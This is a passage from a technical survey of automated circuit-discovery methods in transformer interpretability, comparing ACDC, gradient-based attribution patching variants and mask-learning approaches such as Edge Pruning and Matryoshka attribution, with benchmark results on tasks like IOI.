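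For IOI, an ACDC run with τ = 0.0575 on 50 examples of a single template found nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) later tested ACDC on 30 templates. With 200 examples and about 97% of the edges removed, ACDC's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.92 from the model, which is worse than the score of about 0.69 for a circuit that always gives the two names equal probability. The paper's own method, which learns a mask over the edges, reached 0.25 at the same circuit size.

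Mathwin and colleagues also used ACDC to help work out a previously unknown circuit, the one GPT-2 small uses to complete "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They ran the search with separate nodes for important token positions, and MLP 7 at the word "is" had more incoming edges than any other node. Information about the name seemed to collect there before the model used it at the end of the sentence. They then checked that the attention heads along this route attend to the expected words in unpatched runs.

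### Tests without a reference circuit

Conmy and colleagues also wanted a test that did not depend on earlier researchers being right. They used induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence, in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, no MLPs and a graph of only 305 edges. For each circuit they plotted the number of edges against the KL divergence from the full model on new text. A good method reaches a low divergence with few edges. ACDC did somewhat better than the other two methods, with a slight advantage above 20 edges when zeros replaced the removed activations. This was also the task on which the order of the heads mattered.

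A low divergence could still be misleading if the algorithm builds the behaviour by selecting convenient pieces of the network instead of finding the pieces the model uses. To check for this, the researchers made "reset" networks by shuffling the weights within each layer's query, key and value matrices across the head dimension, along with any MLP biases. This destroys the behaviour while preserving properties such as the average size of the activations. They then used each method to search the reset network for a subgraph that reproduced the original model's output.

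All the methods did much worse on the reset network than on the trained one, as they should. But subnetwork probing and HISP had some success on the reset network when they replaced activations with zeros, and subnetwork probing had a little with corrupted activations too. ACDC was less prone to this. It can only accept or reject one edge at a time, so it probably has less freedom to create a behaviour the network never had. The test covers one kind of damage to a small model, so I don't expect it to rule out spurious circuits elsewhere.

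### Where the search fails

ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name mover heads in IOI. Conmy and colleagues did not recover these heads at any threshold when they used the logit difference as the measure. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, so ACDC treats the removal as an improvement. It can keep raising the logit difference this way until the circuit no longer resembles the model. Some small IOI circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

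Removing negative heads from a circuit increases the KL divergence only slightly. These heads appeared only at very low thresholds, such as τ = 0.004, where the circuit had 443 edges and also included several heads that the manual study had not found.

Conmy and colleagues tried two other ways to solve the problem. One was to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but this was unstable because whenever the subgraph's logit difference was too high, the search discarded useful components to lower it. The other was to keep any edge whose removal changed the logit difference by at least τ in either direction, which should protect negative heads. The resulting circuits agreed with the manual IOI circuit even less than those found using the plain logit difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that still presents ACDC as a standard method, describes the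 pruning rule in this two-way form.

Even using the KL divergence does not ensure that a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a 402-edge ACDC circuit for IOI, holding everything outside the circuit at its mean value. The circuit chose the same name as the model on 97.3% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 11.8% of those it gets wrong. In a separate experiment, they gave errors half the total weight during the search, which raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

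The tracr results are harder to explain away, because those are the only two circuits known for certain. ACDC recovered them only when it replaced activations with zeros. Patching between two lists of the same length cannot detect components that use position alone, because the lists share the same positions. The researchers therefore randomised the position embeddings in the corrupted runs, but ACDC still did not recover the circuits using those runs. Zeros are not a general solution either, because they reduced the AUC for IOI from 0.87 to 0.54.

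In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call the results relatively poor. Atkinson attributes ACDC's fame less to the algorithm than to the idea that researchers can automate circuit discovery and test the automation against known circuits.

### The cost of one pass per edge

ACDC runs a forward pass over all the prompts for every edge it tests, or about 32,000 passes for GPT-2 small. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The tests also have to run in sequence, because each depends on which edges the search has already removed.

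Conmy and colleagues' nine-head IOI run took eight minutes on an A100 GPU, with a single input per head. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. On the larger IOI dataset, Bhaskar and colleagues found that ACDC took 5.2 hours for 200 examples and 11.3 hours for 400 on one H100 GPU. They also studied CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. At GPT-2 small's speed per edge, ACDC would need about 26 days to process 200 examples on CodeLlama-13B, and this estimate doesn't include the far longer time each pass would take through a model 100 times larger.

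*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up each pass by storing most of the attention weights as 8-bit numbers and keeping only the head under test at the full 32 bits. This reduced an IOI run on GPT-2 from 99 minutes to 21, and the AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.96 in the paper's setup. Using 8 bits everywhere reduced the AUC to 0.53, because rounding erased the small differences that ACDC compares with its threshold.

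Estimating all the patch effects at once saves much more computation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, do this with gradients, in two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, EAP, had a higher average AUC than ACDC over IOI, greater-than and the Python task. But on the Python task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges gave better results than EAP alone, and Syed et al. recommend this combination.

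Some researchers still use ACDC by itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose it in 2026 to study how Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters copy a repeated sequence. They argue that gradient methods score edges independently and can select disconnected pieces. In their models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits from EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79–99%.

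With no reference circuit available, they tried 11 thresholds per model and chose one by weighing circuit size against KL divergence. Moving up or down one threshold changed the number of edges by a factor of two or three. The project produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited how many thresholds and repeated runs they could try.

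## Can gradients stand in for thousands of patches?

ACDC is slow because it runs the model to measure each patch effect. Gradients allow a faster estimate because they show how the output would respond to a very small change in each activation. Neel Nanda proposed this method in 2023 and called it attribution patching. Syed and colleagues applied it to edges the same year, creating edge attribution patching (EAP). Variants of EAP now dominate the field. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library with thirteen discovery algorithms, ten of which belong to the EAP family.

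### From a patch to a slope

Take a noising patch that changes a component's output from its clean value z to its corrupted value z′, and let L be the output measure, such as the logit difference. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

L(z′) − L(z) ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z

The left side is the patch effect, and the right side is the change in the activation times the slope of L at the clean value. In GPT-2 small, the change and the slope are both vectors of 768 numbers at each token position, and the dot means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. Apart from the absolute value, this is the formula HISP uses to rank nodes.

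Patching the edge from u to v changes only the input of v, where z′ᵤ takes the place of zᵤ. The estimate becomes

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

The input to v is a sum with one term per edge, so the gradient of L is the same for every edge into v. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes that send outputs and 445 inputs that receive them (432 for the heads, 12 for the MLPs and one for the logits). A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every z′, a forward pass on the clean prompt gives every z, and one backward pass from the clean run gives all the gradients. Computing the 32,491 edge scores then takes only multiplication and addition.

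EAP averages each edge's score over many pairs, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. Because it ignores the sign, edges with positive or negative scores can rank highly. This helps with the negative name mover heads, which ACDC discards when it uses the logit difference. In the IOI results that Syed and colleagues report, edges from the name movers mostly have negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference, while edges from the negative name movers mostly have positive scores.

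However, EAP cannot use the KL divergence as its metric. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient is zero and every edge would score zero.

### The first test against ACDC

EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of the three language tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the higher AUC on the third. Syed and colleagues found this surprising because EAP only approximates the patch effects that ACDC measures.

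The model for the Python task is small enough that the researchers could patch every edge and plot EAP's estimates against the true effects. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the slope of the fitted line suggested that EAP overstated effects by about a factor of two. The worst errors involved edges from the embedding. When the researchers gradually moved one of these edges from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference flattened out, while EAP extended the initial slope in a straight line. They suspect that a blend of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model.

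EAP can recover a circuit even when its estimates are poor, as long as it ranks the important edges above the others. It also scores each edge against the full model, while ACDC's decisions depend on which edges it has already removed, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of the gradient approximation.

### Where the slope misleads

Suppose an activation a affects the output through m(a) = min(a, 1), and a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers m from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient of m at a = 2 is 0, so EAP estimates the effect as (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and ranks the edge at the bottom.

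Transformers have many flat regions like this. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one word barely responds to a small change in its query, though a large change could redirect it completely. The estimate can also be too large. If we start from the corrupted value, as in denoising, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 2, twice the true effect.

Integrated gradients, a technique from 2017 for scoring a network's inputs, addresses this by averaging the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean value. With five steps, the points are a = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the estimate is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. More steps bring the estimate closer to −1.

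### EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues combined this technique with EAP to make EAP-IG. Their version blends the inputs. It mixes the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in m different proportions, runs the model forwards and backwards on each mixture, and averages the gradients at each receiver:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂(input of v), with the sum over the m mixtures

With m = 1, the only mixture is the clean prompt itself, so EAP-IG reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, although m = 3 worked about as well in their tests. EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence, because most of the mixtures differ from the clean prompt.

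A variant by Samuel Marks and others blends activations instead, keeping the prompt clean and moving u's output from its corrupted to its clean value. This is closer to a real patch on u but takes more compute, because changing an early layer's output also changes every later layer, so the method has to treat the layers one after another. In GPT-2 small, it handles one group for the embedding, 12 for the attention layers and 12 for the MLPs.

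| Method | What it blends | Backward passes per pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | nothing | 1 |
| Clean-corrupted average | nothing, but takes gradients on both prompts | 2 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, five steps | token embeddings | 5 |
| EAP-IG on activations, five steps | outputs of one layer at a time | 25 × 5 = 125 |

Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Taking the top-scoring edges overall often leaves nodes with no path to the output, so they built each circuit by starting at the logits and repeatedly adding the edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. They also built circuits from true patch effects, which show how well the same procedure works without approximation error.

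EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task, but the gap varied a lot. The difference in faithfulness was about 0.1 for greater-than and at least 0.2 for naming a capital's country. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP too low. Without that edge, much of the circuit receives only corrupted input. On IOI, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the logit difference was the metric, while true patch effects quickly gave circuits above 0.8.

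It is less clear why EAP-IG works better. Its scores correlate more strongly than EAP's with the true patch effects (above 0.8 on all six tasks), but its average error is not consistently lower, and its ranking of all the edges is further from the true ranking. However, it agrees better with the true ranking on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

Another possible reason is that blending the inputs changes many activations at once. HISP failed on the OR gate 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) with both heads at 1. Patching x alone to zero does not change the output, so an exact estimate of that patch's effect would be zero. If blending the prompts moves x and y to zero together, the slope is 1 whenever their sum is below 1, and five steps give each head a score of −0.4. EAP-IG would then find both heads because it does not reproduce the effect of patching one head alone. Blending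 activations one head at a time would find neither.

The intermediate points on the path may matter little. Averaging just the clean and corrupted gradients did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks, with two backward passes instead of five. In the example with min(a, 1), this average gives the correct effect of −1, but only by luck. With min(a, 0.5), it still gives −1, although the true effect is −0.5.

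Other researchers have changed the integration path or how the gradients are combined along it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that EAP-IG averages the gradients and then multiplies by the total change in an activation. An earlier method, conductance, multiplies each gradient by the activation's change over that step, which is more accurate when the activation changes unevenly along the path. EAP-GP uses the model's gradients to choose each step so that the path avoids flat regions, but it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG. Seth and colleagues include both algorithms and still recommend EAP-IG as the default.

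### Keeping track of token positions

Ordinary EAP sums an edge's scores over all token positions. Haklay and colleagues identify two problems with this. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, as if it had no effect. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

One experiment tested how much cancellation matters by ranking the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small twice, first by the sum of their signed scores across positions and then by the sum of the absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. Rankings made by the same rule on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

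Position-aware EAP gives each component a separate node at every position. This requires a new kind of edge, because attention carries information between positions. For an edge from an earlier position to a later one, the method replaces a single key or value at the earlier position and recalculates the head's output exactly, including the attention weights. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient at the output. The linear estimate covers only what happens after the head, so a flat region in the attention weights does not distort the estimate.

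Positions are easy to match when every prompt has the same length, but phrases that play the same role, such as "the war" and "the Black Plague", can have different numbers of tokens. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the start year, and call the list of spans a schema. They score an edge between two spans by summing the scores of all the token-level edges between them and averaging over the prompts. To test the finished circuit on a prompt, they convert each span-level edge back into its token-level edges.

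The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet can write the schema and apply it. It did better when the researchers marked the tokens with large gradients in the model under study. In the greater-than task, only the last two digits of the start year matter for the answer. Claude put all four digits in one span when it worked without the marks, but separated the first two from the last two when it had them, as the human schema did.

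On the greater-than task, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits without positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of that reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit without positions has to include each of its edges at every position. The advantage also appeared in Llama-3-8B, on IOI and on a test of gender bias in interpreting pronouns. The method still needs prompts with the same spans in the same order, which rules out a lot of ordinary text.

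### Changing the backward pass

Integrated gradients needs several passes because it samples the slope at several points. RelP (relevance patching) needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, as EAP does, but changes how the backward pass treats the nonlinear parts of the model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the rules for this from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs.

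GPT-2's MLPs use the activation function x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary gradient accounts for the change in both factors. RelP holds the scale in layer normalisation constant. It also holds Φ(x) at its current value, so the slope becomes the ratio of the function's output to its input. Using this ratio for min(a, 1) at a = 2 gives a slope of 1/2 and an estimate of −2 × 1/2 = −1, which equals the true effect. The estimate is exact because the ratio is the slope of a straight line through the origin and the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 1, the true effect would be 0 and the estimate −0.5.

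Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with true patch effects on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, patching nodes rather than edges. The table shows the correlations, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
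| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP does much better for MLPs in the GPT-2 models, but slightly worse for attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The correlations are much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested, than for the others, so it is unclear how well the rules would work on even larger models. The rules also depend on the architecture, and someone has to choose them for each kind of layer.

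Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, change the backward pass for a different reason. They argue that the effect of a single patch is often the wrong thing to estimate, because components compensate for each other. Their main example is inside an attention head. Suppose it gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we suppress the first position's score, its weight moves to the second, which has the same value, and the output remains 1. Only suppressing both scores changes it. In general, the gradient for the score of position j is

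sⱼ Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other positions k

where s is a position's attention weight and g is the output's sensitivity to that weight. If all the positions with large weights carry the same information, the differences are zero and so is the gradient.

The method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recalculates the attention weights at a higher "temperature", which spreads them more evenly. Positions with different values then enter the sum and the gradient no longer vanishes.
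- It holds the scale in layer normalisation constant, as RelP does.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. With an input of 3, a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, the product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the input once through the query and once through the key.

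Halving the estimate is correct only if both factors change. If only the query goes to zero, the ordinary estimate of 180 is already correct, and halving it gives 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for a component that affects one factor more than the other. They also assume that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores, an assumption they call naive.

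GIM scored higher than EAP-IG on one of two benchmark measures and about the same on the other. The researchers tested GIM's three changes by removing them one at a time on a related task, scoring the importance of input tokens. The temperature change seems to contribute the least, since removing it usually made much less difference than removing either of the other two. Yet the compensation inside attention heads that it corrects for is common, averaging 65 to 1,200 instances per input depending on the model and dataset.

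### Circuits made of neurons

Gradient-based scores take little compute, so they make finer graphs practical, including graphs with a node for every MLP neuron. Many researchers have avoided neurons because a single concept may be spread over many of them. Instead, they use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features account for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons account for only half.

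Arora and colleagues show that this gap can almost disappear. They studied the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Most of the improvement came from measuring neuron activations before the MLP's final matrix mixes them together. Earlier comparisons had used the individual numbers in the MLP's output, after that matrix. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, makes individual neurons more likely to develop distinct roles.

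Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed most of the remaining gap and needed one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating those 200 removed nearly all of the behaviour. The circuit includes only MLP neurons, though, so the attention heads still work normally in this test.

The connections are far less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

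### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic developed in 2025, apply the same linear estimate to learned features. Goodfire's replication on the greater-than task used this method. Each graph describes how a model reached its answer to a single prompt. To build a graph, researchers first replace the MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. They then run the prompt and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values they take.

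The strength of an edge is the earlier feature's activation times the derivative of the later feature's input with respect to that activation. This is EAP's formula with zero in place of the corrupted activation and a feature's input in place of the logit difference. Everything between two features is linear in the frozen model, so the gradient gives the direct contribution exactly. The method is still approximate because transcoders do not reproduce the MLPs perfectly, which leaves error terms that nobody can interpret, and because freezing the attention weights leaves unexplained why a head attends to a particular word.

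Without a corrupted prompt, the graph can also include components whose effects a matched pair of prompts would cancel out. In an agreement task, for example, it can include components that promote verbs in general, whether singular or plural. Because the graph's edges come from a modified model, testing them requires a separate intervention on the original model.

Arora and colleagues made such a graph with neurons instead of learned features, which avoids the error terms. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. They then scaled each group's activations by various factors in the original model. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling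 the group for the general concept of a state never changed the top answer, even though its neurons had high attribution scores.

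## Can the choice of edges be learned?

Mask learning uses gradient descent to search for the set of edges that works best together. It freezes the weights and trains only numbers attached to the model's edges or nodes. ACDC and EAP do not optimise the set as a whole. ACDC tests edges in a fixed order and never reconsiders a removal, and EAP scores each edge as if the rest of the model stayed intact.

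### Making a yes-or-no choice trainable

In the formula for running a circuit, iₑ was 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for any other edge. Mask learning replaces it with a number mₑ that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so node v receives

Σ [ mₑ · zᵤ + (1 − mₑ) · z′ᵤ ]

At mₑ = 0.3, v gets 30% of the sender's clean output and 70% of its corrupted output. The model's output now changes smoothly with every mask value, so a single backward pass shows how to adjust all of them. Training lowers

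loss = KL divergence between the full and the masked model + λ · (number of edges kept)

The first term keeps the output close to the original, the second pushes mask values towards zero, and λ sets the balance. Afterwards, every mask value is rounded to 0 or 1.

Li and Janson explain that the first term should compare the masked model with the full model rather than with the right answers, because a loss based on right answers would reward a mask for dropping the negative name movers. ACDC drops them when it uses the logit difference as its metric. When the target is the full model's output, no subnetwork can score better than the full model.

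Rounding the mask values to 0 or 1 is the difficult step. In the OR gate 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), for example, heads x and y are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. With both mask values at 0.5, x + y is 1 and the output is still correct. The mask values also add up to 1 when one head is kept and the other is dropped, so a penalty on their total doesn't favor that circuit over the one with two half-masked heads. Rounding the two equal values then either keeps both heads or drops both, which changes the output from 1 to 0.

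Randomly keeping or removing edges during training discourages intermediate mask values. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right output, and each head's edge is kept with a trainable probability. If both probabilities are one half, both edges are removed in a quarter of the runs and the output fails. Probabilities of 1 and 0 keep the same average number of edges and never fail. However, each sampled value jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

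Most mask methods get around this with the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma devised for compressing networks. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

s = σ( (log(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β )

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here θ is the trainable parameter, β is a fixed temperature, and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The second line stretches s slightly beyond that range and clips it, so m can be exactly 0 or 1. With β = 2/3 and θ = 0, m is exactly 0 in 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%. With θ = 3, it is 1 in 80% of draws and 0 in only 1%. Only u is random, so the gradient can pass through the formula to θ. The probability that m is above zero is σ(θ + β log 11), and summing these probabilities in the penalty makes the number of edges trainable as well.

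Without the stretching, s follows the two-option Gumbel-softmax distribution. Some methods combine this distribution with a straight-through gradient, in which the forward pass rounds s to 0 or 1 and the backward pass ignores the rounding. The model then always runs as a real circuit during training, but the gradient is only approximate. DiscoGP (2024) learns masks this way for both individual weights and edges.

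### Subnetwork probing

The mask method that Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC began as a way to study what the language model BERT had learned about grammar, in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021). The usual test trains a small extra network, called a probe, on the model's activations, but the probe may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a part of BERT that could already do the task with the model's other weights set to zero, though they still trained a classification layer on top.

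The masks covered whole neurons by default. The subnetworks labelled parts of speech with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a probe with one hidden layer. Subnetworks defined by only 72 yes-or-no choices, one for each large weight matrix, also did well on this task and on parsing.

Conmy and colleagues adapted this to find circuits by removing the classification layer, training on the KL divergence, and mixing in corrupted activations instead of zeros. Their version still masks nodes rather than edges.

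### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, puts the mask on edges. This takes more memory because each node needs its own mixture of earlier outputs, so every output has to be stored separately. An ordinary transformer stores only their running sum.

Bhaskar and colleagues found it difficult to reach very small circuits by training edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node, which can remove all of its outgoing edges at once. They also replaced the fixed penalty with a target for the share of edges removed and raised that target gradually over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps.

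On IOI with 30 templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit of roughly 400 edges that matched the model as closely as an ACDC circuit of about 1,000 edges did. The advantage was small on IOI with a single template and on gendered pronouns, perhaps because simpler tasks suit methods that evaluate edges individually. Edge Pruning also recovered both tracr circuits perfectly, using zeros for removed edges, as ACDC had done.

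With 200 examples, Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, compared with five hours for ACDC and 21 seconds for EAP. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning took 51 minutes, because the number of training steps stayed the same, while EAP took 3.4 hours. EAP's circuit had a KL divergence of 3.78 from the model, compared with 0.20 for Edge Pruning's. The comparison did not include EAP-IG, which might have narrowed that gap.

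Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which had to label expressions such as "(True and False) or (not False)" as true or false. They found one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with three solved examples.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
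| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The overlap is about 1,700 times what chance would produce, so the model probably uses much of the same circuitry for both kinds of prompt. Finding each circuit took around 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

A circuit with 1,000 edges is still hard to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues explained only one small region, where a head in layer 8 attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it, and a head in layer 10 attends from the next operand back to the operator. They suggest that the two heads compute the expression's value, but did not test this.

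### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson use a different random mask. Each edge has a parameter θ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the edge belongs in the circuit. With w = θ(1 − θ), the mask value is

- a random number between 0 and 1, with probability w
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2

At θ = 0.5, these probabilities are 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. As θ approaches 0 or 1, the edge is almost always fully in or fully out.

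The method updates θ using only the runs in which the mask value fell between 0 and 1. The average slope of the loss over that interval equals the loss with the edge in place minus the loss with it removed. So, on average, the update follows the true effect of patching the edge, as integrated gradients would. The other edges switch on and off at random, so the method measures this effect across many candidate circuits, whereas EAP measures it only in the intact model.

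For IOI, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.22. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges. Uniform gradient sampling also beat EAP and a hard concrete mask over edges at every circuit size, on both IOI and greater-than. Like any mask method, it needs a forward and a backward pass for every training step.

Li and Janson also trained the values that replace removed activations. Using a value from another prompt removes information, but it also inserts information about that prompt, which can distort the computations of later components. Optimal ablation instead gives each node the constant that least harms the model's performance. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, this lowered the best achievable divergence by 32% compared with corrupted activations.

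The best constants depend on which edges are missing, so ACDC and EAP would have to retrain them for every candidate circuit. Mask methods can train the constants and the mask together. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses a version that takes less compute because it trains each component's constant in advance.

### One training run for every circuit size

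An ordinary mask gives a circuit of one size, and finding a smaller one means training again with a stronger penalty. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a single ranking that gives circuits of every size. Every edge or node gets a score, starting at 0. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Choose a budget k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of components.
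2. Set each component's mask value to σ(score + c), with the same c for all of them, chosen so that the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the masked model on a pair of prompts and adjust the scores to improve the output.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every mask value but never changes their order. After training, the circuit of size k consists of the k components with the highest scores. Each circuit therefore contains all the smaller ones, which is why the method is named after Russian dolls. The budget replaces the sparsity penalty, and the method doesn't need to switch individual components at random.

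The first training step is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores start at 0, so every component has the same mask value, and choosing a random budget amounts to choosing a random point on the straight path between the corrupted and clean activations. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step of plain gradient descent are a centred, weighted version of integrated gradients. Later steps can go beyond integrated gradients because the masks by then favour some components, and the gradients reflect which others are present.

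Matryoshka attribution ranks first for edge circuits on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and a result so far above 1 means that many circuits produce a larger logit difference than the full model. This is unsurprising because the training maximises the logit difference instead of matching the model.

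Arora and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, the method beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of component. When they chose small budgets more often, the method moved ahead, but its benchmark score fell somewhat.

In their node-level tests, training separate hard concrete masks for different sizes took about 50 times as much computation and still scored lower. The separate masks were almost nested, so requiring nested circuits probably does little harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, rankings also transferred between related tasks. For example, the same two heads, in layers 15 and 16, scored high on subtraction, addition and a task about months.

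### Learning from known circuits

The methods described so far all start from scratch on each new task. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026) instead train a predictor on models whose circuits are known, then apply it to models that were not used in training. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, uses a graph neural network, which updates its description of each item in a graph using the descriptions of neighbouring items.

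The network receives six vectors for each edge: the sender's clean and corrupted activations, the contributions these make to the receiver's input, and the gradient at the receiver in two forms. EAP calculates its scores from the same quantities, so the network could in principle learn EAP's formula and improve on it. In the selected design, each edge of the transformer's graph becomes a node that exchanges information with the nodes for the edges directly before and after it, so an edge's score can depend on other edges. The network outputs a probability that each edge is in the circuit, and training compares this probability with the known answer.

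The examples come from InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to follow known programs through known circuits, and from eight more that Tan and colleagues trained the same way. They tried 30 new programs, but 21 of the resulting models did not reproduce the program's behaviour. Many InterpBench models share the same circuit, so they removed duplicates and near-matches, which left 25 cases for training and 16 for testing. The training cases fall into only seven groups of related cases, so they offer very little variety to learn from.

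On the test cases, the median AUC for edges was 0.946, and it fell to 0.926 without the exchange of information between edges. EAP-IG, which was not trained on any known circuits, did better than both. This evaluation used circuits at ten fixed sizes, whereas the first column of the table below uses every possible cut-off and a slightly different version of the network. In the other two columns, each method could select at most as many edges as the true circuit has. Precision is the share of selected edges that are correct, and recall is the share of the true circuit's edges that were found. All figures are medians.

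| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

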